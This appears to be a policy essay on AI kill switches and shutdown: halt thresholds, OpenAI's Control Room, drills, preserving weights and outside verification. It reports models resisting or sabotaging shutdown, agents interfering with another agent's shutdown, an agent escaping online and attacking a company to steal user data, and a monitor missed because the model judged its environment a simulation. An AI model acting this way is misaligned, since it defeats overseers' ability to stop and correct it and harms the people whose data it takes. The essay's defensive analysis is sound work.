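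The hold creates a new risk, however. Payments already in the queue will still go out after the model is halted. If responders forget to freeze the queue, the bank will start paying the false invoices about half an hour after the halt and will have paid all 90 within two hours. The halt procedure therefore has to include freezing the queue. If other people's payments share it, staff also need to be able to freeze the agent's payments alone.

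Approval is more of a burden than delay because it takes up somebody's attention. If the agent pays 40 invoices a day and a person has to approve each one, that person will soon approve them without reading them. The wholesaler could require approval only for new bank details, for payments above $10,000, and for every payment once the day's total passes $50,000. The last rule is needed because an agent, or a fraudster manipulating it, can split a large payment into small ones.

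An automatic reviewer could check the waiting payments too. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the incidents it had disclosed. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three main ones. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation. A reviewer of payments should therefore compare each invoice with the order and the delivery record, and give little weight to the agent's explanation.

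Some systems do work that can't wait. A stockbroker that held its orders for two hours, for example, would lose customers. These systems have to rely mainly on automatic limits on the size, number and total value of their actions.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Besides deleting an account, Opus 4.7 downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories from the company it attacked. A company can't make stolen private conversations useless by replacing them, as it can with passwords. Anthropic can delete the copies it holds, which is better than having them on a criminal's server, but it can't fully restore those users' privacy.

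Publication is worse because nobody controls the copies. If a model posts working instructions for a weapon, the website can remove the page within minutes, but someone may already have saved it. Deleting the only copy of something, such as a researcher's field recordings, is also permanent. Paying compensation for a death or injury does not undo it. Decisions that people make because of a model's actions are also hard to reverse. A firm that dismissed an employee over an agent's false report can apologise and offer the job back, but the employee may have moved away.

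Snapshots, holds and compensating transactions cannot undo these harms. An operator can only prevent them, by withholding the data or permission the action needs or by having a person approve it. The operator should take these precautions with disclosure and permanent deletion even when the action looks minor, since a file of addresses takes no longer to send than a price list and the operator can't recall either.

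## Judging whether a kill switch is a real backstop

To prevent further harm, a kill switch seems to need to be fast and reversible. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists safety requirements for AI systems that include versions of both. One is that detecting a problem and intervening must take less time than the AI needs to act. The other is that the way a company deploys the system must not prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown.

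### How fast is fast enough

People supervising busy agents cannot meet the speed requirement if it is taken literally. On the worst day of the attack on Hugging Face, the agents together took an action about every 11 seconds, and nobody can read an alert, understand it and press a switch in that time.

A more useful measure is how long people have before an action's effects become permanent. A stop that takes 90 minutes is fast enough if the wholesaler's bank holds payments for two hours, but even ten seconds may be too slow if the agent can email customers' addresses to strangers. A company can therefore either speed up the stop or delay the action's effects, and delaying the effects is often easier.

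If people can reverse a model's actions, a late halt does less damage, so staff have more time to investigate first. A mistaken halt does less harm when the shutdown itself can be reversed, so staff can then act before they are sure. Staff should usually check before halting a hospital's appointment agent, because its mistakes may be easy to correct and the hospital may find it hard to do without. They should usually halt an agent in a hacking test before checking, because nobody would miss it for a day and they can't undo the theft of a password.

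A switch can be fast and reversible and still fail because nobody uses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, people passed him without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was free to use. An employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. OpenAI's staff also left a run going on 27 June after they had seen its agents misbehave. Someone therefore has to be responsible for pressing the switch, not just allowed to press it.

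### How sure to be before halting

Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *C* the cost of a needless halt, and *L* the loss that a halt would avert. Leaving the model on costs *pL* on average, and halting it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Halting is therefore better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

As an illustration, if a needless halt costs $50 million and a justified one averts a loss of $1 billion, staff should halt the model once they think there is about a 5% chance that the danger is real. If a needless halt costs $500 million instead, they should wait until they think the chance is 33%.

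Delay raises the threshold because it shrinks *L*. Suppose the $1 billion of harm builds up evenly over 20 hours. After ten hours a halt can avert only $500 million, so the threshold for the cheaper halt rises from 5% to 9%. After 19 hours it is 50%. Staff who wait for more evidence may therefore need stronger evidence to justify a halt than they did at the start.

Waiting can still be right, because an investigation may show that the alarm is false. But if the shutdown is reversible, staff can investigate with the model off and restore it if there is no danger. They can't do this if they delete the only copy. Suppose the investigation takes one hour. Leaving the model on for that hour costs $50 million if the danger is real, and turning it off costs $2 million in lost business if it isn't. Pausing the model is then worthwhile if the chance of real danger exceeds 2/(2 + 50), or about 4%.

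This reasoning depends on the pause ending when the investigation does. Fable 5 was off for about 18 days while Anthropic trained a new filter and satisfied the government. At $2 million an hour, 18 days would cost $864 million. For a potential loss of $1 billion, that raises the threshold to 46%. Perez examined forty laws, standards and other AI governance instruments and found that none fully sets out when a halted system may resume. Agreeing on restart conditions beforehand could reduce the cost of a halt more than any improvement to the switch.

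The formula is better for writing rules in advance than for emergencies, when nobody will know *p* to within a few percentage points. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, and many people would want more caution than that. But it helps in judging a rule such as OpenAI's, under which staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the earlier example of a monitor watching 20,000 agents, one alarm in 57 was real in an ordinary week. If each needless pause wastes $10,000 of computing time, pausing at every alarm saves money only if ignoring a real one would cost more than $560,000. A loss that large is plausible for agents practising attacks on computer systems, but not for agents that summarise documents.

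### A switch that acts within 35 seconds

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). On 9 November the company announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

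Each research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. If the job uses a model as an agent, the researchers must also link it to an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe to run. Whenever the job requests output, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring program marks the identifier as stopped, and the engines refuse its later requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the lag between the marking and the refusals to a cache, which presumably lets an engine reuse a recent permission instead of checking each time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the lag.

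The engine is a good place for this control because there are fewer engines and they work in much the same way, while researchers write their own job code and change it often. The halt also doesn't require the job's code to do anything. But ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's code keeps running after Control Room cuts off the model. A script that an agent wrote before the halt could keep contacting other machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports.

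At the peak rate of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about three actions in 35 seconds and 800 in two and a half hours. Control Room can't prevent all of those extra actions, because its 35 seconds begin only after a person or system has decided to stop the job. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment.

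If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse every request until it returns. By mid-November this applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. An attacker can't keep a model running by disabling the switch, but could stop a great deal of research that way. If Control Room were down 0.1% of the time, researchers would lose about nine hours a year. They could tolerate that, but a hospital relying on a public model might not. OpenAI uses separate tools to take down its public services, so the 35-second figure isn't evidence of how quickly it could stop ChatGPT.

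### False alarms and forged orders

The faster a switch works, the less time anyone has to catch a mistaken or malicious order. Barlet, the Illumio executive, told ITPro that a kill switch could do economic harm if people trigger it too aggressively or without clear standards. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline. It opens with a rogue AI that disables air traffic control, attacks the electricity grid and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. If the switch had its own accounts on a separate system, changing the server passwords wouldn't disable it.

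Halting a model could itself cause an accident if air traffic control or the power grid depended on it. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) lists the close connections between power grids and financial systems among the reasons an abrupt shutdown is risky. But models also fail on their own, so a grid operator that can't manage without one for ten minutes is already in danger. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that an AI system should not continue safety-relevant actions until its operators can shut it down safely again.

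Forged shutdown orders are also a practical problem. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A provider should accept a shutdown order only through a channel that proves who sent it, and should require two people to approve a halt that affects many customers.

A two-person rule can cause delay if the company has too few people on call. Suppose each person answers within five minutes 90% of the time. If the company has two people on call and needs both, both will answer in time only 81% of the time. If it has three on call and any two can act, at least two will answer in time 97% of the time.

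Authentication checks will not stop an official or executive who misuses real authority. A time limit would help more. One person could order a pause of an hour or two, which would end unless a second person renewed it and recorded the reason. This would shorten a malicious halt, but responders to a real emergency would have to remember to get the pause renewed. An alert shortly before it ends would make them much less likely to forget.

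### Harm that finishes first, and false confidence

A kill switch can't defend against a single quick, irreversible action, because the harm is done before anyone could press it. But many incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, involve a long series of actions, and stopping the model partway through can still limit the damage.

I worry less that a kill switch will create false confidence than that it will be useless, but managers could respond to a new switch by taking more risks. If a switch prevents 80% of the damage from each incident and the company then runs five times as many risky deployments, total damage is as high as before.

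A dashboard can also be misleading. Gulf News points out that it may show no activity while connected services are still processing an agent's earlier instructions.

The record so far gives little reason for confidence in kill switches. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. The data probably understate how often systems are stopped, because a system halted before it does harm may never enter an incident database. Where a stop was possible in principle but absent, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases involving harms such as deepfakes and fraud mostly lacked the legal authority. Testing the switch and showing the failures to the people who approve deployments would help correct false confidence.

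### Whether prevention deserves the money

Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, blames the July break-in on a test environment he calls "very badly engineered" (The Indian Express, *AI kill switch*, 2026). If he is right, a better test environment might have made a switch unnecessary.

A company can often justify paying for both prevention and a kill switch. Suppose it has a 10% chance each year of an incident that would cost $1 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. Spending $10 million on prevention halves the chance and saves $50 million on average. Spending another $10 million on a switch that averts 60% of the loss in any remaining incident saves another $30 million on average. The switch saves more than it costs unless the yearly chance of an incident falls below about 1.7%.

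This calculation assumes that incidents that get past prevention are no harder to stop than the others. They may well be harder, since an agent that has defeated a company's network controls may also defeat a switch on the same network. That strengthens the case for a switch separate from that network, but it also means the second $10 million may buy less than calculated.

Much of the expense serves both purposes, because the same monitoring can reveal a weakness before an attack and show staff when to halt one. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. There is good reason to design shutdown functions into AI systems from the start. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that building them in is costly and burdensome, particularly where existing technology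 lacks them.

### Keeping the weights after a halt

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a company to preserve the model's weights, which make it possible to restore the model and let investigators rerun the events that led to the halt. Anthropic did this when it replayed parts of the PyPI incident to see which reminders would have made Mythos 5 stop. The operating records alone would not have shown this.

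A preserved copy can also be stolen. At the 2% yearly risk per site in the earlier example, a copy kept for ten years has an 18% chance of theft. An encrypted drive in a vault should be much safer than a copy on a busy network, but the bill sets no security standard for preserved weights, so a company could comply by leaving every copy where it was. The bill also sets no date after which the company may delete the weights.

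The company would do better to keep one or two encrypted copies offline and erase the rest once staff have checked that the preserved copies work. It could split the decryption key among five people so that any three can restore the model. One dishonest employee then couldn't unlock the file alone, and the company could still restore the model if one person lost their part. Investigators who need to run the model should do so in a sealed environment on the company's premises, so that nobody has to make them another copy. When they finish, the company should decide whether the model will ever return to use. If it won't, the case for keeping the weights gets weaker every year, while the risk of theft continues.

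Preserving the records can conflict with stopping quickly. Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt the logs investigators need. The company can avoid this conflict by continuously copying its logs to a separate system that keeps running during the halt.

### What a halt costs the people who rely on the model

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of what the June suspension cost Fable 5's users. The disruption was probably unusually mild. Anthropic had released the model only three days earlier, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and customers could return to the models they had used the week before. Halting a model that businesses had used for a year, or all of one provider's models, would do far more damage.

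Ordinary outages aren't a good guide to how disruptive a shutdown would be either. In December 2025 a routing error temporarily locked thousands of people out of ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users. The Hans India's *ChatGPT Restored After Brief Outage as OpenAI Enters 'Code Red' Mode* reports that the tracking site Downdetector received close to 3,000 complaints, which counts only people who reported a problem. OpenAI fixed the error the same day.

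A lab that halts a research model can lose less than the price of the model's chips suggests, because it can use the chips for other work. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments after finding that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The percentages are of different totals, so they don't show how much of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI also lost time on Astra that extra work on other models can't fully replace.

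Smaller businesses are likely to suffer most from a halt. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that large companies can afford to use a wider range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few. The article advises companies to prepare a fallback for their most important processes.

A business can fall back on a second supplier, but that supplier may not have enough capacity for everyone who switches. Suppose one provider handles 40% of all requests and two others handle 30% each. If the first halts its service and its customers divide evenly between the others, each of those has to handle two-thirds more traffic than usual. An older version from the same provider is easier to switch to, but it may share the fault that caused the halt. For a few critical tasks, such as checking prescriptions, a business should keep enough trained people to work without a model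 for a day or two.

Planned retirements give customers a chance to practise losing a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that some large providers document how they retire a model, and that OpenAI gives customers notice by email. A provider could switch the old model off for an hour a few weeks before its retirement date. Customers whose software broke would learn that their fallback didn't work, and could still use the old model while they fixed it.

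A provider deciding whether to halt a model will give more weight to its own lost revenue than to its customers' losses, and may also overlook harm to outsiders. It can therefore halt too quickly or too slowly. Bhargava told TechTarget that some companies already negotiate for the right to have a vendor's AI stopped. They could also ask for prompt notice of a halt and agree with the vendor on which services it will restore first.

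### Testing the switch

Drills can show whether a shutdown works when people are tired, records are out of date and a partner is slow to answer. The pass marks in this table are suggestions for a large provider.

| What to test | How to test it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and decision | At a random hour, run an agent that crosses a harmless boundary, without telling the staff on call | Staff pause it within an hour |
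| Execution | Record the time of the order and of the last output from any instance | One minute for research jobs, 15 minutes for the public service |
| Number of instances | Compare the scheduler's list, the storage logs and the activity of each server's chips, before and after | All three sources agree, and none shows an instance running afterwards |
| Partners | Send requests to every address, region and reseller | Every one refuses within an hour |
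| Restarts | Reboot some servers, release the batch queue and wait a day | Nothing starts |
| Restoration | Load the preserved copy and compare its checksum and answers with earlier records | The right version returns, with only approved changes |
| Security | Have a team try to block an order, forge one and start the model under another name | Every attempt fails and raises an alert |

The drill should also cover the backup method. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* calls for other means, such as isolating the network, revoking credentials or shutting down the underlying machines, if the normal switch fails. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward as long as the AI systems are confined to data centres. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has called for kill switches in the hardware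 itself, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. These might still work after an agent had taken control of the software, but they would need their own drills.

Drills must be unannounced to test detection and decision-making, but a provider shouldn't switch off a hospital's model without warning. It can test the public service one region at a time, with customers who have agreed to take part, and use simulated traffic for the rest. Full drills will therefore be rare, and a few successes are weak evidence that the switch is reliable. A switch that fails 22% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing twelve drills in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 passes in a row, which is practical only for parts of the system that a company can test automatically.

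Companies should report the slowest result as well as the average. If nine drills take ten minutes each and the tenth takes three hours, the average is 27 minutes, and readers can't tell from that figure that one drill failed.

Asking a model to stop is a poor test of a kill switch, because some models resist shutdown. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions instead of the user's message. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes another study, in which agents interfered with the shutdown of a fellow agent in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These situations were artificial, so the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. But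 they are a good reason to run shutdown drills with groups of agents and never to let one agent control another's off switch.

### What an outsider can check

An outside verifier can choose when to hold a drill, watch it, send requests to every public address and check the company's records against each other. It can also inspect the code that is supposed to refuse requests. Financial Express reports that in September California's governor asked for recommendations on shutdown mechanisms whose effectiveness independent bodies would continually verify. The House bill provides for an audit after an emergency order, which is too late to find out that the switch doesn't work.

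Confirming that the company has declared every instance is much harder. A building's power meter won't reveal one forgotten instance, which draws about 10 kilowatts in a service that uses six megawatts. Random inspections help more. If ten of a company's 5,000 servers run undeclared instances, a verifier who inspects 500 at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one server does, the chance is 10%. The verifier also can't establish that managers would use the switch if it meant losing a large customer, or that a future model couldn't defeat it.

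Verifiers need independence as well as access. McGraw, in The Indian Express, compares evaluators placed inside AI companies to cult members reporting on their own cult, and would prefer companies to disclose more about how they build and test their models. His comparison is too harsh for verifiers who are paid by someone else and can publish without the company's approval. Disclosure also has a drawback, because a detailed description of a switch can help an attacker. Publishing the drill results but not the design would avoid most of that risk. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would exempt nonpublic information submitted under it from freedom of information laws, so the public might see neither the results nor the design.

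### What developers have published

No major developer appears to have published the results of an unannounced, full-scale shutdown drill. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most AI labs have ways to shut down their systems, and that the policy debate should settle how to verify them. OpenAI has explained how Control Room works and given its maximum delay. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has released no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a halt.

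Perez found that the main safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't provide for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 comes closer, because it requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each change would take to reach every endpoint. A verifier could compare the results of a drill with those written estimates.
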